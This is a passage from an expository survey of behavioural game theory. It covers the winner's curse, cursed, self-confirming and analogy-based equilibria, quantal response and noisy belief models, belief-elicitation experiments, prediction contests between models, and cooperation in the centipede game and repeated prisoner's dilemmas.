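The same mistake can cause the winner of an auction to lose money. Suppose an oil field is worth the same to every bidder, but each has only a rough estimate of its value. The bidder with the highest estimate usually wins, so bidders who don't allow for this tend to overpay. In a 1983 experiment, Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars that each held $8.00 in coins. The students' average guess of a jar's value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

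Christopher Avery and John Kagel used a simpler auction in 1997. Two bidders each saw a private number between 1 and 4, and the item was worth the sum of the two numbers. The higher bidder won and paid the other's bid. In the symmetric equilibrium, each bids twice their own number, because a small change in a bid matters only when the two bids are nearly equal, and a rival who bids the same amount by the same rule must have seen the same number. A fully cursed bidder instead bids their own number plus 2.5, the average, which is too much when their number is below 2.5 and too little when it is above.

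Eyster and Rabin found that inexperienced subjects bid about 2.95 + 1.00x, close to the fully cursed rule. Subjects who had taken part in 25 auctions bid about 2.02 + 1.31x, which is nearer to the equilibrium bid of 2x but still far from it. The best-fitting χ was 0.63 for these experienced subjects and 1.48 for the inexperienced ones. The second figure is above the maximum the theory allows, partly because some inexperienced subjects bid more than the item could be worth. Eyster and Rabin admit that a habit of choosing middling bids would produce the same pattern in this auction, but argue that it can't explain the overbidding in most other auctions.

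In Kagel and Dan Levin's 1986 auctions, winners made money on average in all three treatments with four bidders, but lost money in two of the three with seven. Estimates of χ, mostly between 0.4 and 0.9 for groups of four or more, did not tend to rise with the number of bidders. The same degree of cursedness costs more in larger groups because the highest of seven bidders' estimates is usually further above the true value than the highest of four.

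Professionals make such mistakes too. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987) calculated that 13 of 18 firms bidding for oil and gas leases would have earned more by scaling down all their bids. The firms made money overall but lost money in auctions with seven or more bidders. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, cite an experiment in which construction managers who bid for contracts at work did no better than students. They suggest that the managers failed to apply their trade's rules of thumb in the laboratory. They also report that the winner's curse in experiments fades only among extremely experienced bidders.

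Watching rivals may help more than practice. In an English auction, the price rises and bidders can see when their rivals drop out. Cohen and Li's *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) assumes that bidders take account of what they have already seen. It predicts only a small winner's curse in English auctions with many bidders, matching what Levin and colleagues found in a 1996 experiment.

### Is the mistake about other people?

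In 2009 Charness and Levin replaced the company's owner with a card that the bidder turned over. People still bid too much, although they no longer had anyone's behaviour to misjudge. The overbidding largely disappeared when the experimenters rewrote a version with only two possible values as an explicit choice between lotteries.

In a 2025 experiment by Nagel, Niederle and Vespa (not the Nagel of the guessing games), people bid against computers that copied their own past behaviour. Cohen and Li interpret the results as evidence that cursed players do not literally hold false beliefs about what others do.

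Many people seem to know well enough how an owner or a rival will behave, but fail to ask what they would learn from having their bid accepted. If so, the winner's curse is at least partly a failure to maximise. Better information about opponents won't help people who already have the right beliefs but don't use them.

### Beliefs about moves that nobody makes

A player can also be wrong about what would have happened if someone had moved differently. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes equilibria in which each player best-responds to beliefs that are correct about everything that occurs in play, but can be false about how others would respond to moves that nobody makes. Pierpaolo Battigalli had independently introduced the idea in 1987 as conjectural equilibrium.

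Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, illustrate this with an invented example. Two countries want foreign investment, and an international agency decides whether they should grant monopolies to the investor. Under monopoly, a unit of investment yields 1 to the country and 2 to the investor; under competition, it yields 3 to the country and 1 to the investor. Competition therefore gives a higher total, 4 rather than 3, and the investor would still profit.

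The agency tells both countries to grant monopolies. Now and then one of them refuses, and the investor moves all its money to the other. The agency's economists see that a country without monopolies gets no investment, and conclude that the policy is working. The agency never finds out that the investor would invest in both countries if both refused at once, because this never happens.

The same outcome would be a Nash equilibrium if the investor really intended to stay away unless given monopolies. In the self-confirming version, the investor has no such intention, but the agency mistakenly believes it does.

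Fudenberg and Levine point out that if a government wrongly expects a bad policy to work, it will try the policy and see it fail. But if it wrongly expects a good policy to fail, it will never try the policy, so it won't see evidence against its belief.

Experimenting can end such an equilibrium, but it brings a loss now and a gain only later, so impatient players may never try it. If the agency knew the investor's payoffs, it could also end the equilibrium by working out that the investor would still come.

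Even patient players who experiment can keep some false beliefs, because they learn what directly follows an unusual move but seldom what would follow a second unusual move after it. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, use this to explain why a practice such as judging the accused by whether they survive in a river could outlast superstitions that a single experiment would expose.

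### Lumping different situations together

Philippe Jehiel proposed another kind of lasting error in *Analogy-based expectation equilibrium* (2005). Players group situations into classes, learn only how often others choose each action across a whole class, and expect those frequencies in every situation within it. In equilibrium, each player best-responds to these expectations, which match the true averages for each class, weighted by how often each situation arises.

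Here is a numerical version of an example from *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026). Pairs of people play two games equally often and always know which one they are playing.

| You choose | The other chooses | Game 1 pays you | Game 2 pays you |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 2 | 0 |
| a | b | 4 | 3 |
| b | a | 3 | 4 |
| b | b | 0 | 2 |

Suppose everyone plays a in Game 1 and b in Game 2. Someone who sees only the combined record learns that people choose a and b equally often, and expects this in both games. In Game 1, a then seems worth 3 and b only 1.5, so this person plays a. In Game 2, the same calculation favours b. These choices keep the combined record evenly split, so the wrong belief lasts. But in Game 1 opponents always choose a, so switching to b would earn 3 instead of 2. Anyone who kept a separate record for each game would soon discover this.

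Steffen Huck, Jehiel and Tom Rutter tested the idea in 2011 by having subjects play two games and giving them either a combined record of past play or a separate one for each game. Jehiel reports that subjects behaved largely as the theory predicts. When the data were raw and hard to process, some subjects seem to have combined the games on their own. Jehiel says experimental testing of the theory is still in its infancy.

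The obvious difficulty is deciding which situations people lump together. Eyster and Rabin note that the predictions depend heavily on this choice, but they don't consider this a very strong criticism, since economists also have to choose what information players have. Jehiel and Weber (2025) let players choose the grouping that gives them the smallest prediction errors. In some environments, any of several groupings can be stable. In others, no single grouping is stable because the behaviour it produces makes a different grouping more accurate, so players end up using a mixture of groupings.

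### What feedback would correct each belief

Fully cursed equilibrium is the special case of Jehiel's idea in which a buyer lumps all owners together, whatever their companies are worth. The buyer knows that 37.5% of owners accept a bid of 37.5, but not which ones.

| Equilibrium | What players get wrong | What they see | What could correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully cursed | How others' actions depend on their information | Others' actions, but not how purchases turned out | The value of what they bought |
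| Self-confirming | Responses to moves nobody makes | Everything that happens in play | Trying those moves |
| Analogy-based | Differences between situations in a class | Averages over the class | A separate record for each situation |

In general, the less players see, the more false beliefs can survive. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) makes this point about self-confirming equilibria, which become more numerous as feedback becomes less informative.

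Eyster and Rabin suggest that a curse could last if each new generation of bidders sees past bids but never learns what earlier winners' purchases were worth. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), Esponda and Pouzo show that changing the feedback can change which mistake persists. Suppose buyers do see the value of the companies they buy, and wrongly assume that the other companies are worth about the same. Companies bought for 37.5 are worth 28 to the buyer on average, so the buyer next bids half of that, 14. Companies bought for 14 are worth about 10.5, so the next bid is about 5. The bids shrink towards 0, which is the best bid, but the buyer doesn't understand why it is best and still assumes that the companies bought are typical.

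Ball's subjects had this feedback, since they could use their payoff to work out the value of each company they bought. Their bids barely changed, so a lack of feedback cannot explain their mistake.

### The curse without equilibrium

Cohen and Li point to a tension in cursed equilibrium, where players have enough experience to know how often others choose each action but haven't noticed their own losses. They quote Drew Fudenberg's view that the curse, "while real, is not an equilibrium phenomenon", because it usually weakens with experience.

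They therefore separate the mistake from the assumption of correct beliefs. Their procedure is like the one for finding rationalisable actions, except that each round deletes the actions that are not a cursed player's best response to any belief about the others' remaining actions. The actions that survive are cursed-rationalisable.

In the company problem, Cohen and Li also require players to start with the belief that the others might take any available action. An owner then does best to accept any bid above v and reject any below it. The buyer can work this out without experience, and so knows that a bid of b succeeds b% of the time. A fully cursed buyer bids 37.5, the same as in cursed equilibrium. The experiments on this problem are therefore evidence that buyers make the cursed mistake, but they cannot show whether players' beliefs have settled into an equilibrium.

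Level-k models also do not assume equilibrium, and Crawford and colleagues use them to explain the winner's curse. A level-1 bidder expects rivals to bid at random and so infers nothing from their bids. Cohen and Li illustrate how the theories differ with a game in which conditions are good with probability 3/4 and bad with probability 1/4. An informed player knows the conditions and joins a venture only when they are good. An uninformed player must decide whether to join without knowing them. The payoff from staying out is 0, and the payoffs from joining are as follows.

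| | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Informed player joins | 1 | 1 |
| Informed player stays out | −1 | −5 |

An uninformed player who reasons correctly knows that the informed player's absence means bad conditions. Joining is therefore worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5) = −1/2, so the player stays out. A fully cursed player also expects the other to be absent a quarter of the time, but thinks that conditions will be good in three quarters of those cases. The cursed player therefore expects an average payoff of −2 when the other is absent, values joining at 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = 1/4, and joins.

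A level-1 player could also join, but only if they expect a level-0 informed player to join at least two thirds of the time. If they assume, as is usual, that level 0 chooses at random, they stay out. A level-2 player stays out whatever level 0 does, because they expect the informed player to join only in good conditions and so infer from that player's absence that conditions are bad. In level-k models the error comes from the starting guess, and in this game one more step of reasoning removes it. A cursed player repeats the error at every step, so they join however many steps they reason.

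## Which assumption fails in experiments, and which models predict play best?

Row players in McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's matching pennies sessions chose Top more often than in Nash equilibrium, which noisy choice and shallow reasoning both predict. More data of the same kind might not show which assumption failed. Evan Friedman showed why with noisy belief equilibrium, in which players respond perfectly to noisy beliefs, whereas in quantal response equilibrium they respond noisily to correct ones.

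*Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (Friedman and Ward, 2019) describes a theory in which players form a partly random belief about how likely the opponent is to choose an action each time they play. The belief is as likely to be too high as too low, and it tends to be higher when the opponent actually chooses that action more often. The player then best-responds to that belief.

In the running game, Row plays Top whenever Row's belief in Left is above 10%, and Column plays Left whenever Column's belief in Top is below 50%. If Row played Top half the time or less, at least half of Column's beliefs would be below 50%, so Column would play Left at least half the time. Most of Row's beliefs would then be above 10%, and Row would play Top more than half the time, which is a contradiction. So Row must play Top more than half the time. Column usually expects this, and so plays Left less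 than half the time. Column must also play Left more than 10% of the time, because otherwise Row would not favour Top.

Quantal response equilibrium gives exactly the same limits, with Top chosen more than half the time and Left between 10% and 50% of the time. Friedman proved that the two theories allow the same choices in every game of this type, and Friedman and Ward extended the result to sets of games in which Row's prize varies. Choices alone can't distinguish the theories, so experimenters have to find out what the players believe.

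### Asking players what they expect

Experimenters usually ask each subject how likely the opponent is to choose each action, and pay for accuracy. In the better schemes, the answer affects only the chance of winning a fixed prize, and an honest answer gives the best chance whatever the subject's attitude to risk. Experimenters can then test separately whether the subject's choice maximises expected payoff given the stated belief, and whether that belief matches what opponents did.

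*M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) surveys the experiments. In games with three actions for each player, typically between 45% and 75% of choices are best responses to the subject's stated beliefs, compared with about 33% if subjects chose at random. As quantal response models predict, subjects make a mistake less often when it would lower their payoff more. In one of the experiments, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker (2008) asked subjects for their beliefs once in each of 14 games.

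Stated beliefs are generally wrong too, even when subjects play repeatedly and can learn. They still predict opponents' choices better than chance and reflect some strategic thinking. They vary a great deal between people in the same position, and the same person often states different beliefs when the same situation comes up again.

Friedman and Ward wanted to know which kind of noise matters more. They had 164 undergraduates in New York play matching pennies games much like the running game. Row's prize took six values from 1 to 80, and every other winning payoff was 20. In the first stage, the subjects only chose actions. In the second, 110 of them played each game five more times against choices recorded in the first stage, and stated a belief before each choice. They saw no results until the end, so they could not learn from experience.

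Column players best-responded to their stated beliefs 85% of the time and Row players only 64%. Random choice would have given 50%. Column's problem is easier because Column only has to decide whether Top is more likely than Bottom, while Row has to weigh the chance of Left against the size of the prize. Row did worst in the lopsided games with very small prizes.

Subjects' beliefs moved in the right direction when the prize changed. Column players expected more Top when the prize was large, and Row players expected Column to respond with more Right. But the typical belief did not match what opponents did. This contradicts quantal response equilibrium, which requires correct beliefs, and noisy belief equilibrium, which allows errors only if they balance out. The models' assumptions about choice fit the data better. For any given belief, subjects chose the better action more often than the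 worse one, and raising an action's expected payoff made them more likely to choose it.

To compare noise in beliefs with noise in choices, Friedman and Ward fitted a model to each subject's beliefs and choices, then calculated how the subject would have played without one kind of noise or the other. On average, removing either kind worsened the predictions by the same amount.

### Does asking for beliefs distort the answer?

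Asking players to state their beliefs may change how they play. In Friedman and Ward's control treatment, 54 subjects played both stages without stating beliefs, and their behaviour did not change between stages. In the main treatment, Column players behaved much the same in both stages, but Row players became less likely to choose the action with the big prize once they had to state beliefs. Friedman and Ward's best guess is that thinking about Column's choice made some Row players reason further. A level-1 Row player goes for the prize, while a level-3 Row player expects Column to avoid the action that would let Row win it.

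If so, the beliefs that Row players stated in the second stage may differ from the beliefs that guided their choices in the first, and the comparison between Column's actual play and Row's beliefs is slightly unreliable. Row players also scored much higher on a separate measure of strategic reasoning near the end of the session, although Friedman and Ward had assigned the roles at random. Thinking about a conspicuous prize seems to have made people more strategic, which may be another reason a person's level shifts from game to game.

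Stated beliefs can also be poor measurements of what people think. Suppose a Row player in the running game believes that Left has a 12% chance but reports 8%. Playing Top is a best response to the player's actual belief but looks like a mistake given the report. Such misreports may explain some of the 25% to 55% of choices that seem to be errors.

Misreporting can't explain everything, though. Across the five repetitions of a game, a subject's highest and lowest stated beliefs differed by 23 percentage points on average. Changes in a subject's stated belief strongly predicted changes in their choice, which wouldn't happen if the variation were only careless typing. Friedman and Ward also show that their main conclusions hold if a stated belief is only an unbiased signal of the true one.

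Experimenters must also prevent hedging. A subject who is paid for both the choice and the stated belief could choose Top, which pays off if Column plays Left, and report a strong belief in Right as insurance. Goeree and Louis therefore paid for either the game or the stated belief, picked at random in each round, and Friedman and Ward paid for choices and beliefs in different games.

Even when experimenters ask players for their beliefs, they still have to guess the players' preferences. They usually treat a player's points as utility, so they may count an unselfish choice as a mistake.

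### Models that relax both assumptions

If people choose noisily and also misjudge others, a model should allow for both. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson's 1994 model does so with five parameters. *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2017) calls it quantal level-k. Players at levels 1 and 2 respond to the level below by the logit formula, with precisions λ₁ and λ₂. The third parameter is the precision that level-2 players attribute to level-1 players, which may differ from λ₁. The other two are the shares of players at levels 1 and 2.

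Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated these parameters from ten sets of experiments. Their middle estimates were 32% of players at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. Precision for each cent of payoff was 0.16 at level 1 and 0.56 at level 2, but level-2 players acted as though level 1's precision were only 0.05.

We can apply these numbers to McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's game, in which Row's prize was 90 cents and every other win paid 10 cents. A level-1 Row expects Left half the time, so Top seems worth 40 cents more than Bottom, and Row plays it more than 99% of the time. A level-1 Column sees no difference between Left and Right. A level-2 Column, who overestimates the noise in Row's choices, expects Top 88% of the time and nearly always plays Right. A level-2 Row expects Column to choose evenly and so plays Top. Combining the levels gives predictions of 84% Top and 37% Left, both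 higher than the 64% and 23% that subjects played. These sessions are as imperfect a test here as they were for the level-k mixture.

In Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt's noisy introspection model, published in 2004, a player responds noisily to a guess about the opponent, which rests on a noisier guess about the opponent's guess, and so on, rather than having a fixed level. The precision at the kth step is λ₀/tᵏ, where t is greater than 1. After enough steps, precision is close to 0 and the guess is almost random, so the calculation can stop. With a large t, the player treats the opponent as almost random, as a level-1 player does. As t approaches 1, the player attributes nearly the same precision to others at every step, which is closer to the reasoning in a quantal response equilibrium.

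The quantal hierarchy model in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* has a similar structure. Precision at the kth step is βγᵏ, where β controls how well a player responds and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how much reasoning power the player attributes to others at each further step. When γ = 1 and β grows without limit, the model reduces to equilibrium play. When γ is below 1, players treat others as less capable than themselves, as level-k players do.

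The difference from noisy introspection lies mainly in where the noise comes from. In the quantal hierarchy model, a player starts with a default probability p(a) for each action and pays a cost for moving away from it. The player chooses new probabilities f(a) to maximise

Σ f(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ f(a) log(f(a)/p(a))

where U(a) is the payoff from action a. The solution makes f(a) proportional to p(a)exp(βU(a)), which is the logit formula if all the default probabilities are equal. A small β makes thinking expensive, so the player stays close to the default.

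### Ranking actions correctly with the wrong beliefs

All these models need numbers for how noisy people are or how far they reason. Goeree and Louis wanted a theory without such numbers. For player i, let Uᵢ(a) be the expected payoff of action a under i's beliefs, and let Wᵢ(a) be its expected payoff given what the opponent actually does. As before, sᵢ(a) is the probability that i plays a. An M equilibrium requires two things of every pair of actions a and a′:

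- Monotonicity: if Uᵢ(a) < Uᵢ(a′), then sᵢ(a) < sᵢ(a′).
- Consequential unbiasedness: Uᵢ(a) < Uᵢ(a′) exactly when Wᵢ(a) < Wᵢ(a′).

Monotonicity means players choose actions that seem better more often than ones that seem worse. Consequential unbiasedness means their beliefs may be wrong, as long as those beliefs rank the actions correctly. Both conditions concern only order, so the theory predicts a set of choices and a set of beliefs instead of a single point.

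In the running game, the two conditions allow the same choices as quantal response equilibrium and noisy belief equilibrium, but Row can believe that Column plays Left with any probability above 10%. A Row player who expects Left 90% of the time is badly wrong when Column plays it 23% of the time, yet has no reason to switch from Top, because Top is better at both probabilities.

Goeree and Louis prove that the agreement with quantal response equilibrium is general. Apart from borderline cases, M equilibrium allows exactly the choices that can occur in some quantal response equilibrium where players choose better actions more often. It therefore adds nothing to predictions of choices in a single game, but it allows a wide range of beliefs with those choices.

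If each of two players has three actions, any one M equilibrium covers at most 1/36 of the possible combinations of choice probabilities, and all M equilibria together cover at most a sixth. Goeree and Louis use this result to answer Haile and colleagues' objection that quantal response equilibrium can fit anything.

Goeree and Louis tested the theory on five matching pennies games designed to expose weaknesses in rival theories. Row always gained 10 points by matching Column. Column gained 50 points by not matching when Row played A, but only 10 when Row played B. The games differed only in bonuses that players received regardless of their own action. For example, one version gave Row 40 extra points whenever Column played A. These bonuses do not change which action is better or by how much, so Nash equilibrium, logit quantal response equilibrium, level-k and cognitive hierarchy models each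 predict the same play in all five games.

Subjects played each of the five games for eight rounds, with a new partner each time. Their choices and stated beliefs differed across games, and their beliefs were wrong in all five. They best-responded to those beliefs 65% of the time. Average choices and beliefs fell inside the M equilibrium sets in every game. This is a reasonable test for choices, because their set covers only a sixth of the possible combinations, but a weaker one for beliefs, whose set covers about 42%. M equilibrium allows choices and beliefs to differ across games, but it doesn't predict the differences or explain why a bonus that a player can't influence should matter.

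The theory predicted play less well in two games with three actions each, which players could solve by eliminating dominated strategies. In one of them, average play fell outside all four M equilibria. Goeree and Louis suggest that different subjects were playing different equilibria, and show that groups of subjects with similar beliefs mostly fit one equilibrium or another, though they identified these groups after seeing the data. The fit became nearly perfect when they assumed that subjects cared about each other's payoffs.

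### Predicting choices in games the model hasn't seen

A model with more parameters nearly always fits its training data better than a simpler one, so researchers have begun to compare models on games left out of the fitting. Wright and Leyton-Brown collected ten published datasets, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices, all from initial play or something close to it. They split the games into ten parts, fitted each model to nine and scored its predictions on the tenth, leaving out each part in turn. They repeated this ten times with new splits.

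The score is how many times more probable the unseen choices are under the model than under random choice, given as a power of ten because small advantages multiply over many choices. The cognitive hierarchy model scored about 90, so the choices were about 10⁹⁰ times more probable than under random choice. Quantal level-k scored 108.7 on the combined data, the best of the five established models. Quantal response equilibrium and noisy introspection predicted better than level-k and cognitive hierarchy on some of the ten datasets, but worse on others and on the combined data. Wright and Leyton-Brown conclude that noisy choice and limited steps of reasoning are separate features of behaviour, and that a model needs both.

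In 82% of the games, subjects took at least one action that no Nash equilibrium allows, so the theory assigns zero probability to the observed play. To compare Nash equilibrium with other models, Wright and Leyton-Brown let each player choose at random some of the time and estimated how often from the data. In the best-fitting version, players chose at random well over half the time. Even so, this version did worse than every behavioural model on all but two of the datasets.

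A systematic search through variations of quantal level-k found that it was too complicated. A model with only two parameters scored 110.5. It gives all players the same precision and the beliefs of the cognitive hierarchy model, so each player responds noisily to a mixture of all the lower levels. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend it for predicting play in new games, with a precision of 0.20 for each cent of payoff and an average of 1.12 steps of reasoning. A seven-parameter model scored higher, at 113.5, but its predictions varied more from one split of the data to the next.

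They also show that a model's fit to the games used for estimation can be a misleading guide to how well it predicts unseen games. A model's rank by fit matched its rank by prediction only 45% of the time.

### Neural networks and 2,416 games

Researchers chose the games in the ten datasets for particular purposes, often to make Nash equilibrium fail or to separate one level of reasoning from another. Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang applied machine learning to initial play in 2019, but Zhu, Peterson and colleagues point out in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025) that such comparisons still relied on small collections of selected games. Zhu's team generated games by computer instead and collected 93,460 choices by 4,673 Americans in 2,416 games with two actions for each player. Each person played 20 different games, with a new opponent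 every time and no feedback, for a bonus of up to 50 cents.

They then trained a neural network, a flexible statistical model with no built-in theory of games, to predict from the eight payoffs how many people would choose each action. Its accuracy shows roughly how much of the behaviour can be predicted from the payoffs. Zhu and colleagues score other models by their completeness, which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for predicting play in unseen games as well as the network does. The 2024 version of the paper (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues) scores more of the models.

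| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% |
| Level 1 with noisy choice | 77.5% |
| Level 2 with noisy choice | 76.5% |
| Quantal response model with risk aversion and misjudged noise | 86% |
| Level 2 with noisy choice, risk aversion and misjudged noise | 86% |
| The same level-2 model, with noise that varies between games | 96% |
| Neural network | 100% |

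"Misjudged noise" means that players may think others are more or less error-prone than they are themselves. With risk aversion already included, relaxing quantal response equilibrium's assumption of correct beliefs in this way raises the model's score from 78% to 86%. People seem to expect much more noise from others than they show themselves, and the direction of this mistake matches Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimates.

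The last ten points came from dropping the assumption that each person is equally noisy in every game. Zhu and colleagues used neural networks to set the two noise parameters separately for each game and left the rest of the level-2 model unchanged. Changes in people's own noise mattered more than changes in the noise they expected from others. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a game's difficulty affects people's ability to find their own best response more than their ability to work out what others will do.

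To find out what makes a game difficult, Zhu and colleagues looked for payoff features that went with more noise. Games were easier if one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They were harder if they required more steps of reasoning, or if neither action was clearly better than the other across the opponent's choices. The researchers combined such features into a complexity index and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new people. In the more complex games, people took longer and were less confident that they had chosen well, though the correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24.

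### What good predictions leave open

The table shows that adding noise greatly improves predictions, but not how people form beliefs. Quantal response equilibrium, in which players know exactly how others behave, scores the same as a level-2 model in which players imagine opponents responding to a random player. Adding the same two features to each model raises both scores to 86%. A level-2 player who thinks that level-1 players choose almost at random will also behave much like a level-1 player, so misjudging others' noise and reasoning less deeply can produce the same choices. These results closely parallel Friedman's result about matching pennies, but cover thousands of games instead of one.

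The estimated parameters are also hard to take literally. Wright and Leyton-Brown's finding that about a third of people play at level 0 contradicts the view of Crawford and colleagues that hardly anyone does. These people may really choose at random, or they may be using reasoning that the model leaves out. Similarly, the low precision that level-2 players attribute to level 1 may only reflect a belief that some of their opponents are level 0, as in a cognitive hierarchy, because a few level-0 opponents among the level-1 players would also look like noise. Zhu and colleagues found that the feature most strongly tied to noise was inequality between the two players' largest possible payoffs, which they treat as a source of difficulty. But people who care about fairness would also depart from the model's predictions in unequal games, and the model would count this as noise.

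The models in both contests predict how a group of people will divide between actions, not what any one person will do. The contests also provide the least evidence about games like the running example. Zhu and colleagues left out every game without an equilibrium in definite actions, which excluded all matching pennies games. In the 21 games in Wright and Leyton-Brown's collection whose only equilibrium was mixed, quantal level-k did not clearly predict play better than the other behavioural models.

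Another weakness of models that relax both assumptions is that data on choices alone will seldom contradict them. In Friedman and Ward's games with a prize of 80, quantal response equilibrium and noisy belief equilibrium each allow 15% of the possible combinations of choices, while a model with both kinds of noise allows 51%. Stated beliefs make such a model much easier to refute, because each part then has to hold separately. People must choose the better action more often given their stated beliefs, and those beliefs must follow what their opponents do.

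## Why do people cooperate when reasoning back from the end says they should not?

In most of the games so far, each player chooses once. When two people meet repeatedly or take turns, each also has to predict how the other will respond to what has already happened. If they know when the game will end, perfect rationality can lead them to give up large gains they could have shared.

### The last round and the ones before it

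In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player gets $2 if both cooperate (stay quiet) and $1 if both defect (inform). If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose two people who care only about their own money play it ten times, and both know the tenth round is the last.

Backward induction means solving a game from its last move to its first. In round ten, defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does, and there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect. Each will therefore get $1 in round ten, no matter what happens in round nine. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* adds this $1 to every payoff in round nine's table, which changes none of the comparisons. Both players therefore defect in round nine too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Each earns $10 in total, when they could each have earned $20 by cooperating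 throughout.

The prediction holds even if players don't reason back from the end, because it also follows from maximisation and correct beliefs. Suppose each player knows the other's plan, and consider the last round in which anyone cooperates. A player who cooperates in that round could gain $1 by defecting instead, and would lose nothing later because the other player was already going to defect in every remaining round. So no one cooperates in any Nash equilibrium, whether the game has ten rounds or a million.

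### The centipede game

Robert Rosenthal devised the centipede game in 1981 to show how implausible backward induction becomes when a game has many stages. Two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or to pass. These are the payoffs that Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, used in an experiment with chess players.

| Move | Who decides | White gets if the game stops here | Black gets |
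|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Black | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | White | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Black | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | White | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Black | $32 | $128 |
| | Nobody takes | $256 | $64 |

At move 6, Black prefers $128 to $64 and takes. White expects this at move 5 and takes $64 instead of ending up with $32. Black therefore takes at move 4, and so on back to the first move, where White takes $4 and leaves Black $1. Goeree and colleagues point out that the game ends this way in every Nash equilibrium. Levitt and colleagues quote Robert Aumann's remark that most people would say "if this is rationality, they want none of it."

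A little doubt is enough to change the best choice. If White passes at move 1, White gets $2 if Black takes and at least $16 if Black passes. Passing is therefore better whenever White thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that Black will pass. The same threshold applies at every move except the last.

### What a pass tells the other player

White takes at move 5 because White believes that Black maximises. Black takes at move 4 because Black believes that White maximises and that White believes Black maximises. Each earlier move requires another layer of belief, so theorists usually base backward induction on common knowledge of rationality.

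However, Black only gets to choose at move 2 if White has passed, which a rational White was not supposed to do. Black now has evidence against the assumption behind the advice to take. Perhaps White slipped, or is generous, or is hoping that Black will pass too. If Black thinks the chance that White will pass again is more than one in seven, Black should pass. A White player who foresees this has a good reason to pass at the start. Levitt and colleagues attribute this argument to Philip Reny, who noted that common belief in maximisation may hold at the start but cannot hold after the first pass.

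Theorists have reached apparently contradictory conclusions about whether players' shared belief in one another's rationality implies backward induction. According to Dekel and Gul, Aumann derived backward induction from common knowledge of rationality, while Reny and Elchanan Ben-Porath found that common certainty of rationality does not imply it. Being certain of something here means giving it probability 1, and someone who is certain can still be surprised. Dekel and Gul consider common certainty the more natural assumption. In the centipede game above, common certainty of rationality rules out only a plan to pass at every turn, so White could still pass twice. The philosophers Broome and Rabinowicz (1999), in *Backwards induction in the centipede game*, defend the traditional view that the backward induction argument is valid and the game will end at the first move.

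If Reny is right, perfectly sensible people may pass because they can't be sure how the other will interpret it. But two maximisers with correct beliefs would still stop at once. Any explanation of why people who want only money keep passing must therefore give up exact maximisation or correct beliefs, or allow that some players are not like that. (Abraham Neyman gave a different explanation for repeated games, based on limited memory.)

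### Players who ignore small gains

Roy Radner dropped the assumption that players maximise exactly in his 1980 paper *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*. In an ε-equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. A Nash equilibrium is the case where ε = 0.

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds both cooperate until someone defects, then defect for the rest of the game. Each earns $2 a round. The most either could gain by deviating is $1, by defecting only in the last round. That gain averages 10 cents a round over ten rounds and one cent a round over a hundred. If players compare average payoffs and don't care about a cent, both can cooperate for all hundred rounds.

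Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, draw a further point from Radner's work, that a player doesn't need to know when the other will defect. If a player plans to cooperate until the last round unless the other defects first, and the other does, the player ends up at most $2 worse off than with perfect foresight. The player misses the $1 gain from defecting a round earlier, and loses $1 more by cooperating in the round when the other defects. Someone who defects in round one against a partner who would have cooperated to the end gives up T − 1 dollars in a game of T rounds, or $99 in a hundred-round game.

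Radner studied cartels, whose members agree to keep prices high but are each tempted to undercut the others. He found that if an industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, there are ε-equilibria in which the cartel lasts for any given time. If there are many firms and the industry is short-lived, every ε-equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, show that cooperation can depend on when players measure the gain from defecting. In their version, players value later payoffs less than earlier ones. If a dollar next round is worth 95 cents now, a dollar gained a hundred rounds from now is worth less than a cent today, and a player making a plan at the start may well ignore it. But when that round arrives, the gain is a full dollar on top of the $2 from cooperating. If players must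 come within ε of the best payoff, measured at the moment they choose, and ε is less than a dollar, they defect in every round. Radner also considered players who reconsider as they go but compare average payoffs over all the remaining rounds. These players can cooperate until the end is near.

Friedman and Oprea's experiment supports Radner's idea that cooperation depends on how long a player has to gain from it. Pairs of students played 60-second prisoner's dilemmas, with the same total payoffs however often they could change their action. Once behaviour had settled, they almost never both cooperated when they chose only once. Both cooperated about 30% of the time when the minute had eight stages, and nearly 80% of the time when they could switch at any moment. With 60 one-second stages, cooperation came close to the continuous level. Backward induction predicts constant defection however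 many stages there are. Another possible explanation for the rise in cooperation is that people find it harder to reason back through sixty stages than through eight.

### Players who protect a reputation

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) still assumed that players maximise exactly, but not that both players' rationality is common knowledge. In their main model, Row is an ordinary maximiser, but Column thinks there is a small probability q that Row can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous move.

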